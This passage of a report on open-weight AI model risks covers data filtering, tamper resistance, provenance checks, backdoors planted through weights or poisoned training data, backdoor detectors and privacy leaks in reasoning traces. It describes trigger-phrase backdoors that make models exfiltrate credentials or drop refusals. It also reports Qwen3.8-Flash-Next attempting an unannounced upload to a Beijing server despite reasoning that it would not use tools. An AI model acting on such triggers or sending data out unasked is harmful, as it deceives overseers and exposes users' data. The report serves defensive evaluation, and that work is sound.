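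Much of the evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. To filter the data, they searched for suspicious terms, then used a trained classifier to check the documents that contained them. They report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

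The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them further on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as well as models given existing protections after their main training. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

This is a strong result, but the attack was not an expensive one. A common approximation for the number of operations needed to train a model is

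C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For this attack, C is 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10^19. One NVIDIA H100 chip running at a plausible 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about nine hours. The text would be harder to get, since 300 million tokens is roughly the length of 2,000 long books. The experiment suggests that filtering can hold off an amateur or a small group. It doesn't show that filtering would stop an adversary as well funded as the one in OpenAI's gpt-oss study.

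The researchers also found that filtered models could use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt. The same problem arises if the model has a search tool, because it can still read and reason about what it finds. Filtering therefore works best against people who don't know which documents they need. It helps less against an expert who already has them, or when an agent can find them by itself.

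Results also differ between models. OpenAI's filtering of biology data for gpt-oss had little visible effect on the model's scores. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering may explain the difference, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed, which makes their filtering hard to compare. Casper and colleagues also find that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity.

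Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. GLM-5.3 adds a further difficulty, because it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and all its gains came from later training, in which it practised on tasks. Z.ai could have left out the security tasks, but anyone with the already published GLM-5.2 weights and comparable training resources could in principle have made a similar improvement. GLM-5.3 was in effect an unplanned worst-case evaluation of GLM-5.2 that came after GLM-5.2's weights were public.

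### Making safeguards harder to remove

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker's attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. The aim is to make removing a safeguard take nearly as many resources as training a model from scratch.

Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of further training can often undo current methods for making a model refuse harmful requests or "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. In one study, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods, which suggests that the knowledge had never been removed. Even when unlearning succeeds, a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, as they can with filtering.

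Tests of these methods can also mislead, because a safeguard that withstands the attacks its designers simulated may fail against a slightly different one. A developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous model should therefore be wary of relying on tamper resistance that only its own team has tested.

Some researchers are trying to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of a model that the developer could leave out of the published version. Others want to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with permission. According to Tse and colleagues, separable parts have worked only at small scale, and nobody has demonstrated the encryption methods on a frontier model. For now, filtering gives some protection against some attackers in biology, and nothing comparable exists for hacking.

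### The argument for open weights

People disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of models as capable as GLM-5.3 without durable safeguards. According to CBS News, the companies behind the July letter against prohibition acknowledge that open-weight models have "real and distinct risks". They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, and that open models let many more defenders detect and rehearse attacks and find flaws in their own software. Some signatories also have money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run these models, and Microsoft hosts them for customers.

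The best practical example in favour of publishing weights is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help it deal with a break-in in July. The case is partly an argument for better vetting of defenders, since Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2 if it had already had access to less restricted versions of the closed models. But many small organisations will never apply for that access in advance, and a company under attack can't wait for approval, which it doesn't need to use a model on its own servers.

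The Cato Institute makes a more political argument. It considers government restrictions on the American AI industry's development the greatest current risk, because it thinks they would harm innovation and liberty. It also warns that rules against open models would make the United States less competitive. It cites Hugging Face's investigation too, but wrongly names Claude as the attacker. It mentions a January 2026 study in which open models reached more than 90% of closed models' capabilities. That performance gives businesses a good reason to use open models, but it also means that the abilities people worry about may be close to those of closed models.

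### The argument for holding back

OpenAI and Anthropic have given the most prominent warnings. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page and wrote that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The strongest argument for this view is the delay in patching. A model that can turn a newly published fix into an attack could help its user attack anyone who hasn't yet installed the fix, and if the weights are public, nobody can cut off that user's access to the model.

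The letter's signatories also say that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that it seemed "at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models, and OpenAI's warning came weeks after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. However, Thinking Machines, which publishes weights and so has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the danger, also thinks that releasing them indiscriminately isn't safe.

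Nathan Lambert was sceptical of these warnings and had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if someone had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos in April. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stands by his view but is nervous about it. He now doubts that "fine" was the right word, because the software industry faces an expensive change in how it works.

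The October disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because a rise in reported vulnerabilities may partly mean that defenders are using AI well. Lambert doesn't show that open-weight models caused the rise. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In an experiment by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 produced a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer, but a real attacker would still have to get people to visit it.

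### What the two sides dispute

The two sides are closer on marginal risk than they sound. Brockman expects open-weight models to accelerate the threat, and Lambert wrote that a leaked Mythos would look more like an acceleration than a sudden jump. They disagree about how large the acceleration would be and whether society could cope with it. Marginal risk also depends on how much help criminals can already get from closed models. GLM-5.3 adds much less risk if a closed model already gives them similar help than if its safeguards and account bans mostly stop them.

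A second dispute is whether attackers or defenders gain more. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI abilities have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Finding flaws has become much faster, but many organisations still take weeks or months to fix them. In the short run, this probably favours attackers against anyone who patches slowly. Over several years, defenders may gain more, because attackers can't use a fixed flaw against updated software. People who agree on all of this could still disagree about publication if they give different weight to the next year and the next ten.

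They also disagree about whether one developer's restraint matters. Holding back a model gains little if another company is about to publish an equally dangerous one. But GLM-5.3 had no close open-weight substitute in August. Kimi K3 roughly matched it on a general index of ability but was much weaker at writing exploits. Keeping GLM-5.3 closed might have given defenders a few more months, but not years, and only those who used the time to fix their software would have benefited.

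### The rules on publication

Developers make most of these decisions without needing permission. The European Union's AI Act, which has the most detailed rules, partly exempts general-purpose models that have a free and open-source licence and public weights. Providers of these models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

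The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Tse and colleagues list the main duties of these models' providers: evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. These duties don't amount to a ban on publishing the weights. GLM-5.3 might not qualify for the exemption even if it fell below the threshold, because noze considers the model's $10 billion clause incompatible with the usual definition of open source.

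Someone who modifies a model can become its provider under the EU rules if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In principle, this could make a company answerable for a dangerous version it creates. The rule will be much harder to apply to an anonymous person who uploads one.

Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety frameworks and report on new models, whether or not the weights are open. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. Its guidance doesn't require developers to get approval before publishing.

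### Thresholds in the November 2026 framework

Tse and colleagues propose a way for developers to make the decision themselves. They sort models into three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously modified copies | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of reported effects |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict access or release in stages |
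| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, for example in cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

To choose a zone, the developer considers where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together outweigh society's resilience. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should cross this threshold at a lower measured ability than a closed one, because the developer can't add protection later. They also consider a worst-case evaluation with malicious retraining necessary before release.

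It is right to count modified copies when deciding whether a model is green. Letting the threshold vary with the resilience of the society that receives the model is less satisfactory, because published weights reach well-defended and poorly defended countries at the same time. A threshold based on the average country would leave the weaker ones exposed.

The framework also gives no numerical thresholds. It doesn't specify how much lower the limit for an open-weight model should be, or what score would move a model from yellow to red, so two developers could use it on the same model and reasonably reach different answers.

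Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, present the release of GLM-5.3 as a good example of structured access, but they don't place it in a zone. Z.ai eventually published the full weights, which their table allows only in the green zone. That placement would mean that the risk from a copy with almost no refusals was broadly acceptable. It may have been, but outsiders could have judged this only if Z.ai had published its worst-case results. Those results would have been more convincing still if Z.ai had announced before testing which results would stop the release.

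## Checking where a model file came from and what it contains

Open-weight models are usually downloaded as a set of files from a site such as Hugging Face. An organisation that wants to use one should first establish the files' provenance, meaning who made them and whether anyone has changed them since. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance puts this before behavioural testing, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

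A sensible order for the checks is:

1. Identify the publisher. Follow the link from the developer's own website to its repository, since anyone can upload a model under a similar name.
2. Pin a version. Record the identifier of one exact version and download only that, because the publisher can change a repository at any time.
3. Compare hashes. Compute a fingerprint of every downloaded file and compare it with the publisher's.
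4. Verify the signature, if there is one. If there isn't, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording the file's integrity as an open risk.
5. Choose a format that holds only data, such as safetensors.
6. Refuse any program code that comes with the model, or have someone read it before it runs.
7. Load the model first on an isolated machine, with no internet connection, passwords or company data.

Finding the genuine copy of a model can be hard. *DeepSh\*t*, an analysis by the security company HiddenLayer (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025), reports that by the end of January 2025, the month of R1's release, a search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face returned more than a thousand models. Many were legitimate experiments, but an attacker's upload with a nearly identical name is easy to miss among so many.

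### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, so if the hash of a download matches the publisher's, the two files are almost certainly identical. Hashes can also show which files two models share. Martin and colleagues found that three files in R1's repository, including the code that defines the model's structure, had the same hashes as files from DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. This supported DeepSeek's statement that it had based R1 on V3.

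A matching hash is only as trustworthy as the source of the publisher's hash. Someone who breaks into the publisher's account can replace both the model and the listed hash, and the two will still match. Signatures make this much harder. The publisher signs a list of hashes with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the intruder would also need to steal the secret key. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes signing as a basis for trust between model producers and users.

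### Files that can run programs

Developers have often distributed models as pickle files, a Python format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding stored objects, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that delete files or open a network connection. Loading the file runs the instructions, so a malicious file can do damage before the model answers any questions. F5 Labs researchers cited by Help Net Security say attackers have already hidden programs in model files, and they warn that a repository's own scans don't guarantee that a file is safe.

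A safetensors file begins with a list of the names, sizes and positions of blocks of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loading software copies them into memory without running any code from the file. This protects the machine during loading, but it doesn't make the model trustworthy, because a backdoor in the weights is also stored as numbers.

The download may also include code outside the weights. DeepSeek published R1 as safetensors, but its configuration required users to enable `trust_remote_code`, an option that lets Python code from the model's repository run on the user's machine. Martin and colleagues found nothing overtly malicious in the code, but noted that DeepSeek could change it at any time and that other people's copies of R1 might contain different code. An organisation that reviews the code therefore needs to pin that version too, or it may end up running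 code it hasn't reviewed. HiddenLayer sells model-scanning tools, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but anyone could confirm that R1 needed this option.

### Fine-tuned, merged and compressed copies

Many of the thousand R1 search results were derivatives, models made by training the original further (fine-tuning), merging its weights with another model's, or compressing it. All of these change the weights, so test results for the original don't necessarily apply to a derivative.

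A derivative can keep its task scores after losing nearly all its refusals, as Anthropic's altered copy of GLM-5.3 showed. Anthropic weakened that copy on purpose, but ordinary changes can also do damage by accident. That damage probably varies from one derivative to the next, so a buyer has to measure it in each one.

A model's name can be misleading even when the same developer made both the original and the derivative. DeepSeek's smaller "R1" models are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, so safeguard test results for the full R1, good or bad, are weak evidence of how the smaller models will behave.

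Compression also changes the numbers in a model file, so a compressed copy can't match the hashes of the original. An organisation with limited hardware can verify the original and compress it in-house, or use a compressed version that the developer published with its own hashes.

### Backdoors added to a finished model

A stranger who edits a model can add behaviour as well as remove it. In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery showed this with a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. *How abliterated models can get you pwned* reports that the altered model attempted an attack on all 50 prompts that contained a secret phrase and behaved normally on all 50 that didn't. When the researchers ran the model inside Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the phrase made the model send them a project's login credentials. The exercise cost less than $50. Months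 later, the researchers could still change what the backdoor did without retraining the model, so rescanning the file would reveal nothing new.

Fifty normal responses can't rule out abnormal behavior on other prompts, and ProjectDiscovery has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security testing. The attack also depended on a tool that let the model run commands and reach the internet. Still, the demonstration is strong evidence that backdoors don't require unusual resources. The title refers to "abliterated" copies, which have been edited to remove refusals, because that is the most common reason people download weights edited by a stranger.

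A larger demonstration used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in August 2026. Its built-in memory is a large table of learned values that the model looks up as it processes text. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed only the 0.019% of the model's parameters that control how it uses those values. The resulting backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a meaningless trigger string.

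| Harmful requests answered | Original, no trigger | Original, with trigger | Altered, no trigger | Altered, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (115 requests) | 1.7% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 47.8% |
| AdvBench (50 requests) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.0% |

The researchers trained a separate altered copy for each test. Without the trigger, the altered copy answered one HarmBench request and the original answered two, so an ordinary safeguard test would have rated the tampered model at least as safe as the original. The AdvBench copy answered 84 of 100 harmless factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

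This backdoor would matter most to a company that offers the model to the public and relies on its refusals, because a customer who knew the trigger could often get past them. It would matter less to a company using the model internally with trusted staff. More generally, a small change to a model can be enough to create a backdoor. In a second experiment, on a purpose-built model with only 14.2 million parameters, a backdoor confined to the memory worked 96.6% of the time and went off by mistake in 0.1% of cases. Fogel and colleagues set out to show that such attacks are possible, but do not estimate how common they are.

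Provenance checks work well against both attacks, because in each case someone altered a model after its developer had published it. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that compares a model's files with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and rejected the altered copy. The check has to cover every file, because verifying only the main network or only the memory table would have missed the change. That includes chat templates, the small text files that format a conversation for the model, because they can hide backdoors, as Fogel and three of the same colleagues described in an earlier paper.

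### Poison in the training data

A signature can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed it. An attacker could plant one through the training data, much of which comes from public websites that outsiders can edit. Larger models train on more text, so they would be harder to poison if an attacker had to control a fixed share of it, as once seemed true.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to compromise. The team, from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. One hundred documents were too few,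 but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training of two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. For Llama, this held even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

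The study is good evidence that size doesn't protect a model, at least up to 13 billion parameters, but R1 is about 50 times larger. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent steal files under particular conditions might need many more examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from early training would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In one of their experiments, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

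### Suspected cases in released models

Researchers themselves built the backdoors described so far. *Tech extra the model you downloaded*, published in the newsletter siliconsandstudio in August 2026, states that no public evidence establishes a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. A newsletter is a weak source for so broad a claim, and a good backdoor would be hard to find. Two reports from October describe suspicious behaviour in models as released, though neither shows that anyone planted it.

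*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. Code for a US defence contractor's application was 19% more likely to be hackable. Someone at Alibaba could have intended this, or the model could have picked it up from associations in its training data. Because the suspected trigger is the buyer's own identity, a buyer can investigate without knowing the cause by giving the model the same programming tasks with and without the buyer's name and comparing the code.

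The second report comes from Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* describes a test in which Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning trace that it would not use external tools, but then tried to upload a short placeholder text to a server in Beijing. The attempt failed because Cohere's test machine had no internet connection, which supports following the seventh step in the list.

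Outside researchers suggested that Alibaba had trained the model in simulated environments that routinely saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, and that the model had learned to do the same. This seems more likely than espionage, since placeholder text would be of little use to a spy. Critics objected that Cohere had prompted the model with the beginning of a network command and let it fill in the address. Cohere replied that it did this only afterwards, to look for an explanation, and that the original attempt happened without such prompting. It also published its records and a script for reproducing the behaviour. The cause matters for judging Alibaba, but files leaving a company's network are a problem for that company whatever the cause.

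### What testing without failures can prove

Suppose an organisation runs 3,000 prompts and sees no failures. If the model fails on a fraction p of prompts like these, and the prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n prompts is

(1 − p)^n

With n = 3,000 and p = 0.1%, this comes to about 5%. A model that failed more often than one time in a thousand would therefore pass the test less than 5% of the time. If a model passes, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. The limit is roughly 3/n, so 300 prompts without a failure would give a limit of about 1%.

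Cohere's case shows how tests can miss rare failures. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, a test covering 3,000 actions would have at most a 3% chance of catching it. A test of 3,000 prompts might have a considerably better chance, because a single prompt can lead an agent to take dozens of actions. But a busy service could still encounter failures that its tests missed. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week might see up to 100 attempts.

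Testing more prompts helps find rare failures but hardly helps find secret triggers. The 0.1% limit applies only to inputs like those in the test, and an attacker will choose a trigger that ordinary inputs don't contain. A model can pass a million normal prompts and still fail on every prompt that contains the trigger. The tester also wouldn't know the trigger's form. Even if they knew it was three letters followed by four digits, there would be about 176 million possibilities, so 3,000 guesses would have roughly a 1 in 59,000 chance of including the right one.

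### How well backdoor detectors work

Detectors look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model, to avoid relying on guesswork. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. The method samples text from the model, because the model may repeat fragments of its poisoned training examples. It then looks for recurring strings and ranks them by their effects on the model's output and internal attention. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or what the backdoor does.

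*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a scanner on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of them. It focuses on fixed phrases and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise, that a backdoored model leaks its poisoned examples, on one of these more difficult triggers, an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have set the backdoor off. They didn't test the rest of Microsoft's method, but it has little to analyze if the model doesn't leak those examples.

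A newer detector looks for the backdoor trigger in a fine-tuned model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the detector identified the exact trigger in all 14 tests of ordinary backdoors. The result is more convincing because the researchers fixed their method before these tests, but with only 14 tests, the true success rate could be as low as about 81%. Real attackers would presumably disguise their backdoors, and when the researchers did so in SmolLM2, a family of small models, the detector repeatedly missed the same two.

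Backdoors in small models can also evade other detectors, if the organiser of a public contest is right. In *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, ArianVR offered $51,200 to anyone who could find the backdoor in one of seven versions of a 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 model. The organiser claims that every open-source scanner they tried passed all seven as clean, and that several rated a clean version more suspicious than the one with the backdoor. A contest organiser has a reason to make the puzzle sound hard, so this claim needs independent confirmation.

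Catching a backdoor when it activates may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. Researchers have trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity when it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that some probes score above 99% on a measure of how reliably they rank misbehaviour above normal activity. Those results come from models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. A probe might not work on a different model family or against an attacker who had trained the backdoor to evade it.

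For now, a clean scan is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. A scan that finds a possible trigger is more useful because the organisation can run the model on an isolated machine and test the trigger.

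## Where prompts, reasoning traces and logs go

Suppose an employee of an insurance company asks a reasoning model to draft a reply to a complaint and pastes in the customer's record, which includes her name, her policy number and a note about a medical claim. Copies of the record may end up in the prompt, the reasoning trace, the reply and the logs of every system they pass through, and who holds those copies depends on who runs the model.

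| Who runs the model | What they keep | Who can read it | For how long | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Prompts, account details and device data | DeepSeek, its sister companies and suppliers, and sometimes the authorities | At least as long as the account exists | China's, and often that of the user's country |
| A third-party host | Whatever its contract and settings allow | The host, its subcontractors, and sometimes the authorities | Whatever the contract provides | That of the host, the servers' location and the customer |
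| The insurer itself | Whatever its own software logs | Its administrators, and anyone who breaks in | As long as it chooses, within the law | Its own, and that of the servers' location |

The model's developer receives the record only in the first case.

### DeepSeek's own service

DeepSeek (2026) says in its current privacy policy that it stores users' personal data in China and keeps what they type for as long as they have an account. It may use the data to train its models. It may also disclose data to law enforcement, public authorities or copyright holders if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. BAA Atlas' *Does DeepSeek train on your data?*, an unsigned web page, reports that users can opt out of training, but that opting out neither deletes the data DeepSeek already has nor stops it from keeping new data.

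The insurer's request would violate this policy, which tells users not to submit sensitive data, such as health information, about themselves or anyone else. The insurer could instead build its own application on DeepSeek's platform, but the policy doesn't cover the people who use such applications. The insurer would have to tell its customers how it handles their data and find out separately how long DeepSeek keeps the prompts.

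In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had also left a database on the internet that anyone could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys in plain text, and a visitor could have taken full control of the database. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported the problem. It is not clear from Wiz's report whether anyone else had already copied the data. Because the chats were in a log, deleting a conversation in the app might not have deleted this copy.

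Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted against the service in the same month. According to its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, DeepSeek said it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Garante found that people who had already registered could still use the website, and that the GDPR did apply. It imposed a "definitive limitation", with immediate effect, on DeepSeek's processing of data about people in Italy. Among its reasons were that DeepSeek's privacy policy was incomplete and available only in English, that the company had no representative in the EU, and that it stored data in China in violation of the GDPR's safeguards.

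The order concerns DeepSeek's service, not its weights. An Italian insurer that runs R1 on its own servers sends DeepSeek no customer data, but it still has to comply with the GDPR.

Several governments also restricted DeepSeek on official devices. Texas banned it from state-issued devices on 31 January 2025, and Taiwan and Australia restricted its use by government bodies within days. These measures make the most sense for the app and website, which send data to DeepSeek. But Australia's order covers DeepSeek's products as well as its apps and web services, so it may also bar government agencies there from running the weights.

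DeepSeek has since changed some of its terms. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged* reports that in February 2025 the company removed typing patterns, which can help identify a person, from the list of data it collects. The current policy names a representative for the EU and the UK and gives a legal basis for each use of data. These changes address two of the Garante's complaints, at least in the policy's wording.

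DeepSeek still stores the data in China. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the data goes there directly from the user, with no European company in between. A representative gives European customers somewhere to send a complaint, but doesn't change who holds the data. Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek* (2025), a law firm's guide for businesses, warns that some trade laws restrict or prohibit certain data transfers, so customers outside China may also face restrictions at home.

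### The same questions for an American provider

Someone who avoids DeepSeek because it is Chinese still has to check what another provider does with their data. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2026) doesn't apply to content that OpenAI processes for business customers, such as users of its programming interface (API). An employee who pastes the record into a personal ChatGPT account therefore sends it to OpenAI under different terms from a colleague who uses the insurer's business account.

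A court order can also extend a provider's normal retention period. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times. The order stayed in force for months. It didn't affect API customers with a zero-retention arrangement, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

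The provider's nationality still matters, because it affects which authorities can demand the data and how easily a customer can challenge them. A European insurer would find it much harder to enforce its rights in a Chinese court than in a European one, even though China has data-protection laws and Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026) says that the company complies with them. US authorities can also require an American company to hand over data that it stores in Europe.

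### What a third-party host changes

Choosing a European or American host for R1 avoids sending prompts to DeepSeek, but the host can still read them. It may store prompts to investigate abuse, fix faults or settle billing disputes. It may also keep the reasoning traces, even if its contract mentions only "inputs and outputs" without saying whether a trace counts as an output.

The company the insurer pays may not run the model itself, because some services pass requests on to other hosts. Each company in the chain could keep its own log. A promise to keep data on European servers resolves this only if it also covers logs, backups and access to them by staff outside Europe.

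If the record is about someone in the EU, the insurer will usually need a contract that requires the host to act only on the insurer's instructions, keep the data secure, and delete or return it when the service ends. The GDPR requires such terms whenever one organisation processes personal data on another's behalf. A host that refuses them is unsuitable for this request.

### What can leave a self-hosted server

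An insurer that runs the model itself can keep the record within its own systems, much as Hugging Face kept its credentials in-house by using GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. Some people overestimate how much protection this provides, while others underestimate it.

The text a model produces leaves the machine only if some software sends it, so Chinese weights can't send data to China by themselves, as some people worry they will. An upload also needs a network connection. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's attempted upload to Beijing failed because Cohere's test machine was offline.

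Self-hosting a model does not automatically keep data private. The program that runs the model may save every prompt, and a monitoring tool may copy those logs to another company's cloud. Some software also sends its developer usage data, called telemetry. If the model has a search tool, a customer's name may end up in a query to a search company. An attacker who hijacks an agent can also make it send out the customer's record.

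The simplest mistake is to leave the server open to the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, has no built-in authentication, so anyone who can reach the server can use it. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same computer. However, the setup in Ollama's official instructions for Docker, a system for packaging software, also accepts connections from other machines, and many tutorials tell users to allow them too.

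Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned every public IPv4 address almost daily for a year. They found 10,473 open Ollama servers on 14 February 2025 and 16,059 on 13 February 2026. Over the year they found open servers at 152,137 different addresses, though the median address appeared on only five days. A server's address can change, so the daily count is a better guide to how many servers are open at once.

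The total for the year is close to the 175,108 hosts that SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted over 293 days of scanning. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, also found that 48% of the hosts advertised the ability to call tools and 26% had reasoning models. The 48% may include hosts whose models can request tools but aren't connected to any. An open server with access to company files would be far more dangerous than one that can only write text.

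Many of the servers may contain nothing private. By January 2026, about 6,400 servers a day, roughly 40% of all the open ones, listed a tiny model called smollm2:135m, which is a strange choice for serious work. Xu and colleagues suggest that people set up some servers with common models and then left them alone. Others could be decoys that researchers run to observe attackers. Owners still can't rely on nobody finding their servers. Zenity Labs, a security research group, recorded roughly 60,000 probing requests to its own decoy AI servers from 235 addresses between February and June 2026.

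An open Ollama server lets strangers run its models, add new ones or delete them. If the software has a flaw, they may also be able to read other people's prompts. NewMaxx (2026) describes one such flaw, disclosed in May 2026, that could reveal system prompts, access keys and other users' conversations from a server's memory. Ollama had released a corrected version in February without labelling it a security update in the release notes. NewMaxx also cites an estimate of 300,000 exposed servers, nearly 19 times the daily count in *Ollama in the Wild*, without explaining the difference.

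Owners of open servers rarely install updates. For five earlier flaws, Xu and colleagues found that at most 2.9% of the addresses running an old version had a corrected one by the end of the study. Many of the other addresses had disappeared, so some owners may have updated and moved, but most of the servers that stayed online had not been updated.

Default settings seem to make a large difference to how many AI servers are left open. Benjamin Marr, of the security company Intruder, scanned several AI products for *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*. Of more than 5,200 Ollama servers, 1,652 (about 32%) required no authentication. For Open WebUI, a chat program that asks users to log in by default, the figure was 24 out of more than 12,000 (0.2%). Chat programs often store conversations, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that one chatbot in the scan exposed a user's entire conversation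 history.

### Why reasoning traces can repeat private data

A reasoning model can leave information out of its final reply but still include it in the reasoning trace while working out whether to disclose it. The trace may appear in the chat window, a developer's debugging tool or a log. If the insurer shows customers only the final reply, its staff may not notice that the trace contains the medical note.

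In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open-weight models, some of them reasoning models. They invented 20 people with 26 items of personal data each, and eight tasks such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment, for a total of 4,160 combinations of person, item and task. In each, the model saw the person's profile and a request for the item, which it was supposed to share only if the task called for it. The researchers also told the models to write placeholders instead of real data in their traces.

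The models mostly ignored the instruction to keep personal data out of their traces. Even R1, which followed it best, used placeholders in only 5% of its traces. The eight reasoning models used real personal data in 19% to 78% of their traces, with R1 at 49%. Some of these traces concerned data that the model was right to share in its answer, so the figures don't measure how often the wrong person would have learned something. Such an instruction is still a weak safeguard.

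The researchers then made three of the models reason for longer, increasing the limit from 175 to 1,050 tokens. The privacy of the answers improved by about 10 percentage points, but personal data appeared in the traces about 12 points more often. A tester who read only the answers would have concluded that longer reasoning made the models safer.

Hiding the trace from users isn't fully reliable either. On average, the models accidentally continued their reasoning in the answer 5.55% of the time. In 24.7% of cases in a separate test, a simple attack on the trace extracted at least one more item of personal data than an attack on the prompt alone. All the personal data described fictional people, and most of the tests used single questions instead of realistic work, so the rates in an insurer's system could be quite different.

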